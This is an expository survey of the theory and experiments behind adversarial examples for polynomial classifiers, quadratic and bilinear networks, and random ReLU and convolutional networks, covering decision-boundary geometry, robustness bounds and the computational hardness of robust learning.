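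### Why a higher limit is not enough

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard conclude that adversarial examples result from classifiers that are not flexible enough for the difficulty of their task. This is close to the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, who also note that a linear classifier can't keep its score constant near each training example while giving different scores to different examples. A network with a hidden layer can approximate any function if the layer is large enough, so it can at least represent a robust classifier.

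For the line images, the conclusion is correct in a strong sense, because every accurate linear classifier is fragile and a robust quadratic one exists. However, the quadratic theorem is an upper limit, and a high upper limit doesn't rule out fragile quadratic classifiers. On the four-pixel images, consider the score

(x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄) − (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)²/4.

The score equals 4a + 4a² for vertical lines and −4a + 4a² for horizontal ones, so the classifier is perfectly accurate. It also satisfies the conditions of the theorem, with K = 1. But if the left column is bright, subtracting a from both pixels in the right column makes the score zero. The L2 size of this change is a√2, or 0.07 when a = 0.05. This quadratic classifier is therefore less robust than the best linear one, and ten times less robust than the quadratic classifier that uses the line's direction.

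The general class of quadratic classifiers contains all linear ones, so the most robust accurate classifier of degree 2 is at least as robust as the best of degree 1. But the larger class also adds new fragile classifiers, and which classifier we get depends on training. Training can matter a lot even when the degree stays the same. Tanay and Griffin trained linear SVMs whose deviation angles ranged from 4 to 83 degrees on the same digits.

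Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard interpreted the higher limit more cautiously in the journal version of their paper than in the preprint. In the preprint (2015), they wrote that it suggests adversarial examples are harder to find for more flexible classifiers. In the journal version, they wrote that it suggests robust classifiers exist in flexible families, and that the theorem does not imply every quadratic classifier is more robust than every linear one. Their experiments support this caution, because trained quadratic SVMs were more robust than linear ones on digits but not on photographs.

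Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried to train more strongly curved models. They used several kinds of networks with quadratic units, including units that respond only near a stored template. Every model with enough quadratic suppression to resist attacks had a high error rate on its training data when trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. The researchers suspected that the near-linear behaviour that makes models easy to train conflicts with the non-linear behaviour that would protect them.

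Changing the training objective did help an ordinary network. Training a larger version of the MNIST network on attacked digits as well as clean ones cut its error rate under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. That attack takes a single step, so a stronger attack could well find more errors. Still, the improvement suggests that the network could be more robust than ordinary training had made it.

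### The computational cost of degree 2

Even when a robust quadratic classifier exists, finding it can be too hard for any fast algorithm. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan proved this for L-infinity changes in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019). They assume that some degree-k classifier labels every input correctly under every change of up to ε per coordinate. Given labelled examples, an algorithm must output a degree-k classifier whose error rate under changes of up to ε/γ is as low as we ask. The factor γ measures how much robustness the algorithm gives up, with γ = 1 meaning no loss. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in the number of examples, which must itself be polynomial in the number of coefficients and the required accuracy.

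Without an attacker, linear programming can efficiently find a polynomial classifier of any fixed degree that puts every training example on the correct side of the boundary, if one exists. The score of a given input is linear in the polynomial's coefficients, even when it is not linear in the input, so each training example gives a linear inequality that the coefficients must satisfy.

At degree 1, robustness adds little difficulty. The worst change is ε·sign(w), as in the linear explanation, and it moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The algorithm must keep every training example's score at least that far on the correct side of zero. This condition is convex in the weights, so an efficient algorithm can satisfy it without loss of robustness (γ = 1).

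At degree 2, finding the worst change is hard because it means maximising a quadratic polynomial over a box with 2^n corners, and the best choice for one coordinate can depend on the choices for all the others. Awasthi and colleagues replace the n numbers in the change with vectors of length at most ε, and replace products of the numbers with dot products of the vectors. A fast algorithm can solve this easier problem. Its maximum is at least as high as that of the original problem, so if even this maximum is too small to change the label, the input has no adversarial example within ε.

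Otherwise, the algorithm uses a random Gaussian direction to turn the vectors back into numbers. The expected score equals the maximum of the easier problem, and with high probability no coordinate changes by more than a constant times ε·√(log n). After a few tries, the algorithm finds a change that is at least as damaging as any within ε, though it may be larger than ε by a factor of order √(log n). Using this procedure during training gives a robust learning algorithm for quadratic classifiers with γ of order √(log n). For n = 3072, √(log n) is about 2.8 with natural logarithms, and this must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant.

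Awasthi and colleagues also proved that some loss is unavoidable at degree 2, under the standard assumption that NP ≠ RP (roughly, that fast randomised algorithms can't solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check). For any target error rate below 25%, no efficient algorithm with γ = 1 can always find a quadratic classifier that meets it, even when one with no errors under attack exists. If the target error rate is low, the problem stays hard even with slightly more loss allowed.

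The proof encodes a hard optimization problem in the training data. The problem is to find the largest value, Q, that a quadratic polynomial p(x) can take when each variable is +1 or −1 and every term of p multiplies two different variables. The proof adds one more coordinate, z, and considers the classifier with score p(x) − z at the input where x = 0 and z = 2ε. An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε can raise p(x) to ε²Q and lower z to ε. The label survives every allowed change only if Q is less than 1/ε, so checking the classifier's robustness at this one input solves the optimization problem.

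A single input would not make learning hard, because a classifier that always gives the same label is robust there. Awasthi and colleagues therefore add about n² more labelled inputs, chosen so that any quadratic classifier that labels them all correctly must be close to p(x) − z. A learner that could always find a robust quadratic classifier, or report that none exists, would then solve the puzzle. The puzzle also explains the size of the loss. Dividing the allowed change by γ divides the attacker's effect on p by γ², so an algorithm that loses a factor of γ in robustness still estimates Q to within a factor of order γ². The best known efficient algorithms for the puzzle estimate Q to within a factor of order log n, which matches a loss of √(log n).

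This shows that once the boundary can be curved, at degree 2, finding a robust classifier can be computationally intractable, even when one exists and the data is sufficient to identify it. But it is a worst-case result about data designed to be difficult, so it doesn't show that finding a robust quadratic classifier for photographs is hard. It also doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that outputs another kind of classifier, such as a neural network.

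The difficulty of finding the worst change also affects measurements of robustness, because the failure of one attack is weak evidence that an input has no errors nearby. Awasthi and colleagues adapted their method to networks with one hidden layer and compared it with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that takes many small steps. They trained a network on MNIST to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and picked 800 digits on which the standard attack failed. Their method found adversarial examples within the same limit for 244 of them.

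## Experiments with polynomial classifiers

A family of classifiers can contain robust members that training never finds, so theoretical limits aren't enough to predict how robust a trained linear or quadratic classifier will be. Early experiments measured this robustness on images. Later ones used an artificial task in which the researchers could write down a trained classifier's decision boundary exactly.

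### Support vector machines of degree 1, 2 and 3

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard compared a linear SVM with SVMs using polynomial kernels of degrees 2 and 3 on two binary classification tasks. An SVM with a polynomial kernel of degree k works like a linear SVM whose inputs are products of k pixel values, so its boundary is the zero set of a polynomial of degree k. They also tried RBF kernels, which build the score from bell-shaped bumps centred on training images. Narrower bumps make the classifier more flexible, much as a higher degree does.

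The first task was to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, with 2000 training and 1000 test images, each shifted slightly at random. The second was to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, with 1000 training and 1000 test images. All images had an L2 length of 1, so a change of length 0.08 is 8% of the image's length. For each training image, an optimiser searched for the smallest change that would alter the classifier's label. The noise columns below give the length at which 1% of random changes alter the label.

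| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: mean distance | Digits: noise | Photos: test error | Photos: mean distance | Photos: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | 7.0% | 0.08 | 0.97 | 21.3% | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| Degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 2.15 | 15.3% | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 2.51 | 15.0% | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| RBF, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 | – | 16.0% | 0.04 | – |
| RBF, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 | – | 13.1% | 0.06 | – |

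On the digits, a higher degree went with a more distant boundary. On the photographs it did not help at all.

The average distance from a training image to the nearest one of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image keeps its boundary at least half that far from the training images, which averages 0.36 for the digits and about 0.2 for the photographs. A boundary could therefore be several times farther from the photographs than any of these SVMs achieved, although copying the nearest label might well be less accurate on new images. The theoretical limit for quadratic classifiers was also well above the distances the SVMs achieved, at 0.87 for the photographs if the classifier makes no errors.

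The distances come from an attack, and Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard note that it gives only an upper bound, because the optimiser may miss the nearest boundary point when the boundary is curved. If the optimiser missed that point more often at higher degrees, the distances could show a false trend. But the values in the noise columns, which don't depend on the attack, also rise with degree on the digits and not on the photographs.

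We can also use the noise columns to look for small, scattered pockets of the other label. For a flat boundary, the noise length should be √n/2.33 times the distance, or 12 times for the digits and 24 for the photographs. The linear SVMs match this. For degrees 2 and 3, the ratios are 10 to 12 for the digits and 22 to 25 for the photographs. They would be much higher if the attack had found pockets that random noise mostly misses. As far as the attack could detect, then, these curved boundaries behave much like flat ones near the training images.

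There are no noise figures for the RBF classifiers because they often assign only small pockets of the input space to one class and the rest to the other, so noise may never change the label of an image in the second class. The narrow RBF classifier nevertheless had the most distant boundary in both tasks. A classifier can therefore divide the input space very unevenly and still be the most robust of the group near the training images.

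Accuracy is a bigger problem for the comparison between degrees 1 and 2. The linear SVM made seven times as many test errors on the digits as the quadratic one, so we can't tell whether the larger distance at degree 2 comes from the curved boundary or from a better fit to the task. The comparison between degrees 2 and 3 is fairer, because their error rates differ by only four images in a thousand on the digits and three in a thousand on the photographs. The distance was larger at degree 3 by about a quarter on the digits and, judging by the noise column, perhaps a fifth on the photographs. But each result comes from a single training run on one pair of classes, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

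The distance to the decision boundary depended more on the data than on whether the polynomial had degree 2 or 3. The quadratic and cubic boundaries were about six times farther from the digits than from the photographs. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that the boundaries of neural networks were also much farther from MNIST digits than from CIFAR-10 photographs.

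### A quadratic network on two spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network to tell apart concentric spheres of radius 1 and R = 1.3 in n = 500 dimensions. They had a formula for the true label and the exact distance to the nearest error. Researchers working with photographs have no such formula and, in most cases, don't know that distance exactly.

The network has one hidden layer of h units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The network then adds up the squares, multiplies the total by a number w and adds a negative number b. If the result is positive, the network classifies the input as belonging to the outer sphere.

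The boundary of such a network is always an ellipsoid centred at the origin. The weights of the hidden layer form an h by n table, and multiplying an input by any such table amounts to rotating the input, stretching it by factors s₁, …, s_n along the new axes, and rotating the result. The last rotation doesn't affect the sum of the squares. If z is the input after the first rotation, the score is therefore

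w·(s₁²z₁² + … + s_n²z_n²) + b.

Dividing by −b and writing α_i for w·s_i²/(−b) turns this into Σα_i z_i² − 1, so the boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_n·z_n² = 1.

On the inner sphere the squares z_i² add up to 1, so the left-hand side is a weighted average of the coefficients α_i. It stays at or below 1 everywhere on the sphere exactly when no coefficient is above 1. If some α_i is above 1, the network is wrong at the points where the i-th axis meets the inner sphere. On the outer sphere the squares add up to R², so the left-hand side is R² times a weighted average, and it stays at or above 1 exactly when no coefficient is below 1/R². Ignoring ties on the boundary, the network is therefore perfect if and only if every α_i lies between 1/R² and 1 (here, between 0.592 and 1), which means that the ellipsoid fits between the two spheres.

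Gilmer and colleagues trained the network with 1000 hidden units on a stream of 50 million fresh examples, and all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range. The network made no errors on either sphere, so it had no adversarial examples there.

They then limited the training set to a million examples. The network still made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while the figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹, so the two may describe different training runs. In either case, the random test had almost no chance of finding an error, since even at a rate of 10⁻¹¹ it would take about 100 billion points to find one.

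### How wrong coefficients cancel out

Each z_i² is about 1/500 for a typical point on the inner sphere, so Σα_i z_i² is close to the average of the coefficients. The classifier therefore labels such a point correctly if that average lies between the limits 1/R² and 1, even if few of the individual coefficients do. The safest average is the midpoint, (1 + 1/R²)/2, or about 0.796.

Suppose the first 250 coefficients are 1.296 and the other 250 are 0.296. All 500 are outside the allowed range, but their average is 0.796. The network makes an error on the inner sphere only if the first 250 coordinates account for more than 70.4% of the squared length of the input. They account for 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so fewer than one random point in 100 billion is misclassified.

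Gilmer and colleagues estimate such error rates with a bell curve. They generate a random point on the inner sphere from n independent standard normal numbers u_i, divided by their joint length. An error then occurs when

(α₁ − 1)u₁² + … + (α_n − 1)u_n² > 0.

The sum has mean Σ(α_i − 1) and variance 2Σ(α_i − 1)², and for large n it approximately follows a bell curve. In the example with 250 coefficients of each kind, this approximation gives an error rate of about one in a billion, which is more than a hundred times too high. Their figures of 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹¹ are therefore rough, but the conclusion that errors are extremely rare does not depend on the exact values.

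An attacker who knows the coefficients can find an error immediately. In the same example, the attacker can take a typical inner point and make its first 250 coordinates about 19% larger and the others about 23% smaller. The point stays on the sphere but reaches the network's decision boundary. This change has an L2 length of 0.21, while two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. Random noise doesn't have this effect because it enlarges some coordinates in each group and shrinks others.

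An attacker may not need to see the weights. An ellipsoid in 500 dimensions has only about 125,000 free parameters, and *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) shows that on the order of n² queries are enough for an attacker who can only submit inputs and observe the network's outputs. The lower bound it proves is only of order n.

### Training away from a perfect solution

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the network trained on a million examples only needed a better starting point by starting it with all its coefficients in the right range. Before training, the network gave points on the inner sphere a 0.0016 probability of being on the outer sphere, and points on the outer sphere a probability of 0.9994. Training from there reduced the average loss on test data, but the worst-case loss rose sharply and the number of wrong coefficients grew with it. After 1000 steps, adversarial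 examples existed again.

This happens because the training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident on typical inputs, even if the network already labels every input correctly. A single coefficient outside the allowed range barely changes the network's output on a typical input, so the average loss does little to prevent it.

A network can even ignore much of the input and still make very few errors. Gilmer and colleagues consider a classifier that adds up the squares of only the first 760 of 2000 coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. The total is about 0.38 on the inner sphere and 0.64 on the outer one, and it varies so little that the estimated error rate is 10⁻¹⁴. Training a network that was too small produced a similar result. A network needs at least 2000 hidden units to be perfect at n = 2000, yet the trained network, with only 1000, had estimated error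 rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one.

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) trained a quadratic network with 90 hidden units on inputs with 100 coordinates, drawn from spheres of radius 0.8 and 1. Small changes that led to errors were hard to find. But the score doesn't depend on at least ten directions of the input space, so moving an inner point along them to the outer sphere changes the true label but leaves the score, and therefore the network's label, the same. For a typical inner point, this takes an L2 change of about 0.4, twice the gap between the spheres. The prediction-change definition doesn't count these errors, because the network's label stays the same.

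### ReLU networks on the same spheres

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1000 units on 50 million examples with n = 500. It too made no errors on 20 million random points. They then searched for errors by taking small steps that raised the loss, rescaling the input after each step to keep it on its sphere, where the true label is known. On average, the nearest error they found was 0.18 from a random point of the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

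If a network makes no errors on 10 million samples from the inner sphere, its error rate there is very likely below 3 in 10 million. Errors at that rate can be at most about 0.22 away on average, which happens when they form a single cap. The ReLU network's errors were only slightly closer than that.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space give some idea of the boundary's shape. In a slice along random directions, the boundary nearly matched the circle halfway between the two spheres. In a slice through an adversarial example, the boundary was badly warped, and the network confidently classified some points more than 2 from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere. In another slice, spanned by two adversarial directions, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice meets the outer sphere. Such slices are extremely rare, so these errors still occupy almost none of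 the sphere.

The results depended strongly on the input dimension n. For the same kind of network trained with n between 10 and 90, the attack eventually stopped finding errors, though some may have remained. At n = 100 the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7, and at n = 500 it was 0.18.

To compare architectures, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on training sets of different sizes. A third were quadratic networks, a third used the two-layer ReLU network, and a third were ReLU networks with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They recorded the error rate and the average distance to an error at several points during training. Whatever their architecture, networks with the same error rate had about the same average distance to an error, and this distance was close to the largest the isoperimetric theorem allows. In this task, a degree-2 boundary was therefore no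 more robust than the boundary of an equally accurate deep network. The comparison covers only networks that made some errors in a million samples. The quadratic network's advantage appeared later in training, when it could reach zero errors and the ReLU network did not.

Other methods may need less data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on the distances between data points gives a nearly perfect classifier for the two spheres from a modest training set, even under attack. However, its guarantee only covers changes up to (R − 1)/8, or 0.0375 for these radii.

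### Reading adversarial inputs from the weights

The coefficients α_i show where a quadratic network's errors are without any search. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied the same idea to networks trained on MNIST. Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. Without bias terms, the score for each digit then contains only terms of degree 2, and a suitable rotation turns it into

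λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where the v_i are perpendicular directions in the input space (eigenvectors) and the λ_i are positive or negative numbers (eigenvalues). This has the same form as the score on the two spheres, except that the coefficients can be negative.

Only a few eigenvalues for each digit were large. The leading eigenvectors often resembled strokes of the digit and were similar across training runs. Keeping only a handful of them reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

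To build an adversarial change for the digit 3, Pearce and colleagues chose one of its leading eigenvectors, v_i, and calculated an image m with v_i·m = 1 and v_j·m = 0 for every other eigenvector v_j in a chosen set. Adding a multiple t of m to an input x changes one term of the score from λ_i(v_i·x)² to λ_i(v_i·x + t)² and leaves the terms for the other chosen eigenvectors unchanged. They constructed m without using training images or running the network. Adding the same m to many different digits made the network misclassify many of them as 3s. It reduced accuracy much more than a copy of m with shuffled pixels, even when the network was trained on images with added noise.

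In networks trained without noise, some eigenvectors also gave large weights to pixels at the edge of the image, which are dark in nearly every digit. Pearce and colleagues made a network fail by changing only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting predicts this kind of error, because these pixels hardly vary in the data. Adding noise during training largely removed these edge patterns.

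These experiments show that a trained quadratic classifier can have adversarial inputs that follow directly from its weights. We can't conclude from them whether degree 2 is better or worse than other degrees, because Pearce and colleagues did not measure the distance to the nearest error or compare it with the same distance for other classifiers of equal accuracy.

Interpreting the weights also gets harder as the degree rises. Each extra bilinear layer doubles the degree, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) reports that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. Three layers of width 512 give about 134 million eigenvectors.

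### Exact distances

For quadratic boundaries, we can calculate the L2 distance exactly and don't need an attack. The line from an input z to the nearest point of the ellipsoid meets the surface at a right angle. It follows that the coordinates of the nearest point are z_i/(1 + tα_i), where t is a single unknown number that satisfies

α₁z₁²/(1 + tα₁)² + … + α_n·z_n²/(1 + tα_n)² = 1.

Clearing the fractions gives a polynomial equation of degree 2n in t, so there are at most 2n candidates for the nearest point. A computer can find the right one quickly even for images, so the L2 problem is easy at degree 2. Finding the worst L-infinity change, however, is computationally hard.

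Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, count the candidates for networks of higher degree. A sufficiently wide network with n inputs and one hidden layer of cubic units typically has 3·(2ⁿ − 1) candidates, most of which have complex coordinates and so aren't real inputs. That is 45 for n = 4, but about 3 × 10²³⁶ for MNIST images. Their method tracks all the candidates and keeps the nearest real one, which makes it exact but limits it to very small networks. Some cubic networks have fewer candidates. For simplified attention modules with ten inputs, the largest count was 1155, whereas the formula gives 3069.

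### What a test at matched accuracy would need

A clean way to test the effect of degree would be to train polynomial classifiers of several degrees on the same data and compare their distances to the decision boundary at equal error rates. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard did something similar for depth, training convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and stopping each at an error rate of about 35%. The average distance to the boundary rose clearly from one layer to two, but hardly at all from two to three. Making a one-layer network wider had almost no effect. However, depth is not the same as degree, and stopping training early may itself affect where the boundary lies.

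A better test would plot distance against error rate over many training sets and stopping points, as Gilmer and colleagues did for the spheres. It would also have to vary the regularisation at each degree. Regularisation alone strongly affected the tilt of Tanay and Griffin's linear boundaries, so anyone comparing degrees at one setting could easily mistake its effect for that of degree. With enough settings, one could compare both the typical and the most robust classifier of each degree at a given error rate. Repeating the experiment on several pairs of classes, with several runs for each, would show whether a difference like that between 0.19 and 0.24 is reliable.

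The distances are straightforward to measure at degrees 1 and 2. At degree 3, calculating them exactly is infeasible for images, so the test would need a guaranteed lower bound on each distance as well as the upper bound from an attack.

In a related test, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied the largest second derivative of a network's activation function, which measures how sharply the function can bend, and used adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Robustness was highest when this value was between 4 and 10, for two architectures and three training methods. Both smaller and larger values made the networks less robust, so neither "too linear" nor "too non-linear" describes the whole pattern.

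A test of whether errors are dense in the input space would also have to measure from random points of the cube, where attacks are less reliable. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) found that the fast gradient sign method worked much worse at points away from the training data, because the gradients there were vanishingly small. The exact calculation for quadratic boundaries avoids this problem, since it uses only the weights and works from any starting point.

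## What is proved about neural networks with random weights

Theorems published since 2020 show that, in a network with random weights, nearly every input has another input close by with a different label. Most of the proofs rely on the network being almost linear around the input, so they don't show that adversarial examples are caused by the complexity of deep networks. Complexity might still be the cause, since deep networks can compute far more complicated functions than linear, quadratic and cubic classifiers, and a complicated enough function can have errors close to every input.

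### How depth raises the degree

Each layer of squaring units doubles the degree, as a bilinear layer does, so ten layers can compute a polynomial of degree 2¹⁰, or 1024.

A ReLU network's score is not a polynomial, but its number of linear pieces can grow just as fast. Two ReLU units can compute

2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding the result into a copy of the same two units gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and so on. After ten layers there are 1024 straight pieces, each running between 0 and 1. A classifier that checks whether the result is above 1/2 changes its label 1024 times, and every number from 0 to 1 lies within 1/2048 of a change. A polynomial classifier needs a degree of at least 1024 to reproduce these labels, and a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 1023 ReLU units.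 The deep network needs only twenty.

Depth is therefore a cheap way to put a boundary close to every input. That doesn't tell us whether ordinary networks do this.

### Four theorems

The networks in these theorems are untrained. Their weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, usually Gaussian, which is also how training normally starts. The label is the sign of a single output. We can take the input x to have length √n, so that its coordinates are about 1 in size, and scale the weights so that the weighted sum at each hidden unit is also about 1 in size.

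*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first of these results, for networks that narrow sharply from layer to layer. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) allowed a much wider hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) extended this to more layers. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width.

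| Theorem | Activation | Layers | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU | Any fixed number | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | Follows the gradient continuously |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Smooth | Two | Less than exponential in n | One gradient step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | ReLU | Two | From about n·(log n)² to about exp(n^0.24) | One gradient step |
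| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU | Any fixed number | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Nearly any | Any fixed number | Any, provided every hidden layer grows with n | One gradient step |

In each case the L2 change is of order 1/√n times the input's length, except that Daniely and Schacham's bound has an extra logarithmic factor and Montanari and Wu's has an extra factor that can grow as slowly as we like.

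All four theorems fix an input first and then draw the weights. For any nonzero input, the chance that the attack changes the label approaches 1 as n grows. So if the attack fails on each input with probability at most 1%, then at least 90% of networks have a label change close to at least 90% of inputs. The theorems require random weights, but the inputs can have any distribution, so the results apply to photographs as well as to points spread evenly through the cube. The concentration theorems, by contrast, need the inputs to be spread out.

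### Why one gradient step is enough

Bubeck and colleagues study a network with m hidden units and the score

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_m·ψ(w_m·x))/√m.

Here ψ is the activation function, each w_i is a vector of n random weights with Euclidean length about 1, and each a_i is +1 or −1 at random.

The score is small because its m terms have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum is typically of order √m, so f(x) is about 1 in size for any m and n. With ReLU units, f(x) follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.71.

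The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate. With ReLU units, its length is also about 0.71. At n = 3072, a function that kept this slope over a distance equal to the input's length would change by about 39. The score is much smaller, so a short step can bring it to zero if the gradient stays nearly constant along the way.

The gradient stays nearly constant because moving x by a distance r changes a typical w_i·x by only about r/√n, which is 0.036 for r = 2 and n = 3072. A ReLU unit's slope changes only if its weighted sum crosses zero. This happens for about 1% of units when the step's direction doesn't depend on the weights, and the gradient then changes by about 15% of its length. But an attacker chooses the direction by looking at the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the change for all short steps at once. They take a fine grid of steps and show that the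 chance of a failure anywhere on the grid is small.

Suppose the score is positive and the gradient changes by at most a quarter of its length during the step. A step that would lower the score by twice its value if the gradient were constant then lowers it by at least one and a half times its value, so the score becomes negative.

An input's distance to the decision boundary is roughly the size of its score divided by the length of the gradient. For ReLU units, this ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it is below 0.67 for half of inputs and below 1.96 for 95%. At n = 3072, these distances are 1.2% and 3.5% of the input's length. The distance from a fixed input to a random hyperplane through the origin has almost exactly the same distribution, so in this respect a random two-layer ReLU network is about as fragile as a random linear classifier.

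### More layers and other activations

This estimate of the distance does not change with depth. Bartlett and colleagues show that the gradient of a random ReLU network at a fixed input points in a uniformly random direction, however many layers there are. The score is the dot product of the gradient and the input, so the score's absolute value divided by the gradient's length has the same distribution as for a random hyperplane.

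The difficult part of the proof is showing that the gradient stays nearly constant. Bartlett and colleagues split the change in the gradient into one term per layer, each caused by the units in that layer that switch on or off. They bound each term using the width of the narrowest earlier layer, because the signals that pass through a layer can't vary in more dimensions than the layer has units.

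The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit and gives no guarantee for a network of ordinary size. Its proof requires the smallest width, counting the number of inputs as a width, to exceed a power of the logarithm of the largest. For one hidden layer that power is 240, so if the remaining unspecified constant is 1, a network with equal widths would need about 10⁷⁸⁰ units per layer.

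Some limit on depth is also necessary. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the depth grows as a suitable power of n, a random ReLU network can compute a nearly constant function that gives every input the same label. (Montanari and Wu describe this depth as exponential.) The ratio of score to gradient still suggests a nearby boundary, but the gradient changes too quickly for the estimate to be valid. Montanari and Wu note that random networks become rougher as they get deeper. If a deep random network still gives each label to a fair share of evenly spread inputs, concentration of measure guarantees that most of those inputs are near a label change, though a single gradient step might not find it.

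Montanari and Wu compare the score at x only with the score at the end of the gradient step, so they don't need to prove that the network is almost linear everywhere around x. Calculating the score and gradient at x reveals only a few weighted sums of the weights, so the rest of the weights can be treated as freshly drawn. This gives the joint distribution of the two scores and shows that the score is nearly linear along the gradient, though it may bend in other directions. Their result therefore covers activations whose slope jumps, and networks with no upper limit on width.

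We can use their calculation to see how degree affects the distance to the boundary. For a standard normal g, let A be the average of ψ(g)² and B the average of ψ′(g)². In a wide two-layer network, the score has standard deviation √A and the gradient has length √B, so the step needed to change the label is about √(A/B) times the absolute value of a standard normal variable. If ψ is the Hermite polynomial of degree k, such as g² − 1 for k = 2 or g³ − 3g for k = 3, the network is a polynomial classifier of degree k, and B = kA. Half of inputs are then within about 0.67/√k of the boundary, if n is large enough for that degree.

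For degree 100, that is 0.067, compared with 0.67 for a hyperplane and 0.0067 for a hundred evenly spaced parallel hyperplanes. Raising the degree brings the boundary of these random polynomials closer, but much more slowly than in the best constructions.

### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) studies these networks, again using concentration of measure. If every activation is odd (ψ(−t) = −ψ(t)), reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the score. Apart from ties, each label therefore covers half of all rotated copies of an input, and most copies lie close to one with the other label. A random first layer has no preferred direction, so the original input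 is as likely as any copy to lie close to the other label.

Only the first layer has to be random in this proof. It can be followed by any number of other layers, of any width and with any weights, as long as those weights do not depend on the first layer. For a fully connected first layer with n = 3072, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability that the label changes within a distance of 18% of the input's length. The figure for a random hyperplane is 3%, so the guarantee is loose, but it applies at a realistic size. For convolutional layers, the guarantee depends on the number of values at each position. A colour photograph has only three, which is too few for a useful guarantee.

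Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the distance to order 1/√n times the input's norm, where n is the number of values in the input. A single gradient step finds such a perturbation with probability at least 95%. They point out that this distance is essentially the smallest possible in general, since changing the label of a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of the same order. Their proof requires smooth activations and a fixed depth. The number of channels in every layer, including the input, must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of positions, so three colour channels may again be too few.

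### Flat boundaries instead of pockets

Near a typical input x, the random two-layer networks that Bubeck and colleagues study do not have the scattered pockets conjectured in 2013. If the gradient changes by at most a quarter of its length within some distance of x, the score can't reach zero until the input has moved at least 80% of the distance that a linear function would require, so an attack can't find a pocket closer than that. The boundary beyond is nearly flat, so random noise must be much larger than an aimed change to cross it.

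This is only a local description. Bubeck and colleagues note that the score may be very complicated over distances comparable to the input's length √n. A network can thus divide the whole input space in an intricate way and still have a nearly flat boundary close to almost every input. The theorems for random networks partly support the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, because they show that boundaries can be close to inputs without the function being strongly non-linear at the scale of the attack.

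### Changing only a few coordinates

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* concerns attacks that change few coordinates but may change each by any amount. It describes a neural network's classes as intertwined in a fractal-like way, with every input close to every class, though its first example uses only flat boundaries. Twenty hyperplanes can divide a high-dimensional space into 2²⁰ cells, or about a million. If the hyperplanes have random directions and the dimension n is well above 250, changing two coordinates is usually enough to move from any point to any chosen cell.

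Moving an input far enough in one direction puts it on a fixed side of each of the 20 hyperplanes, wherever it started. The argument is based on counting the patterns of sides that can be reached this way. Changing two given coordinates in different proportions produces 40 of the 2²⁰ possible patterns. With n = 250 there are 31,125 pairs of coordinates, which produce about 1.2 million patterns, counting repeats. In an experiment with random hyperplanes, the pairs covered about 35% of all patterns, and the share rose quickly with n.

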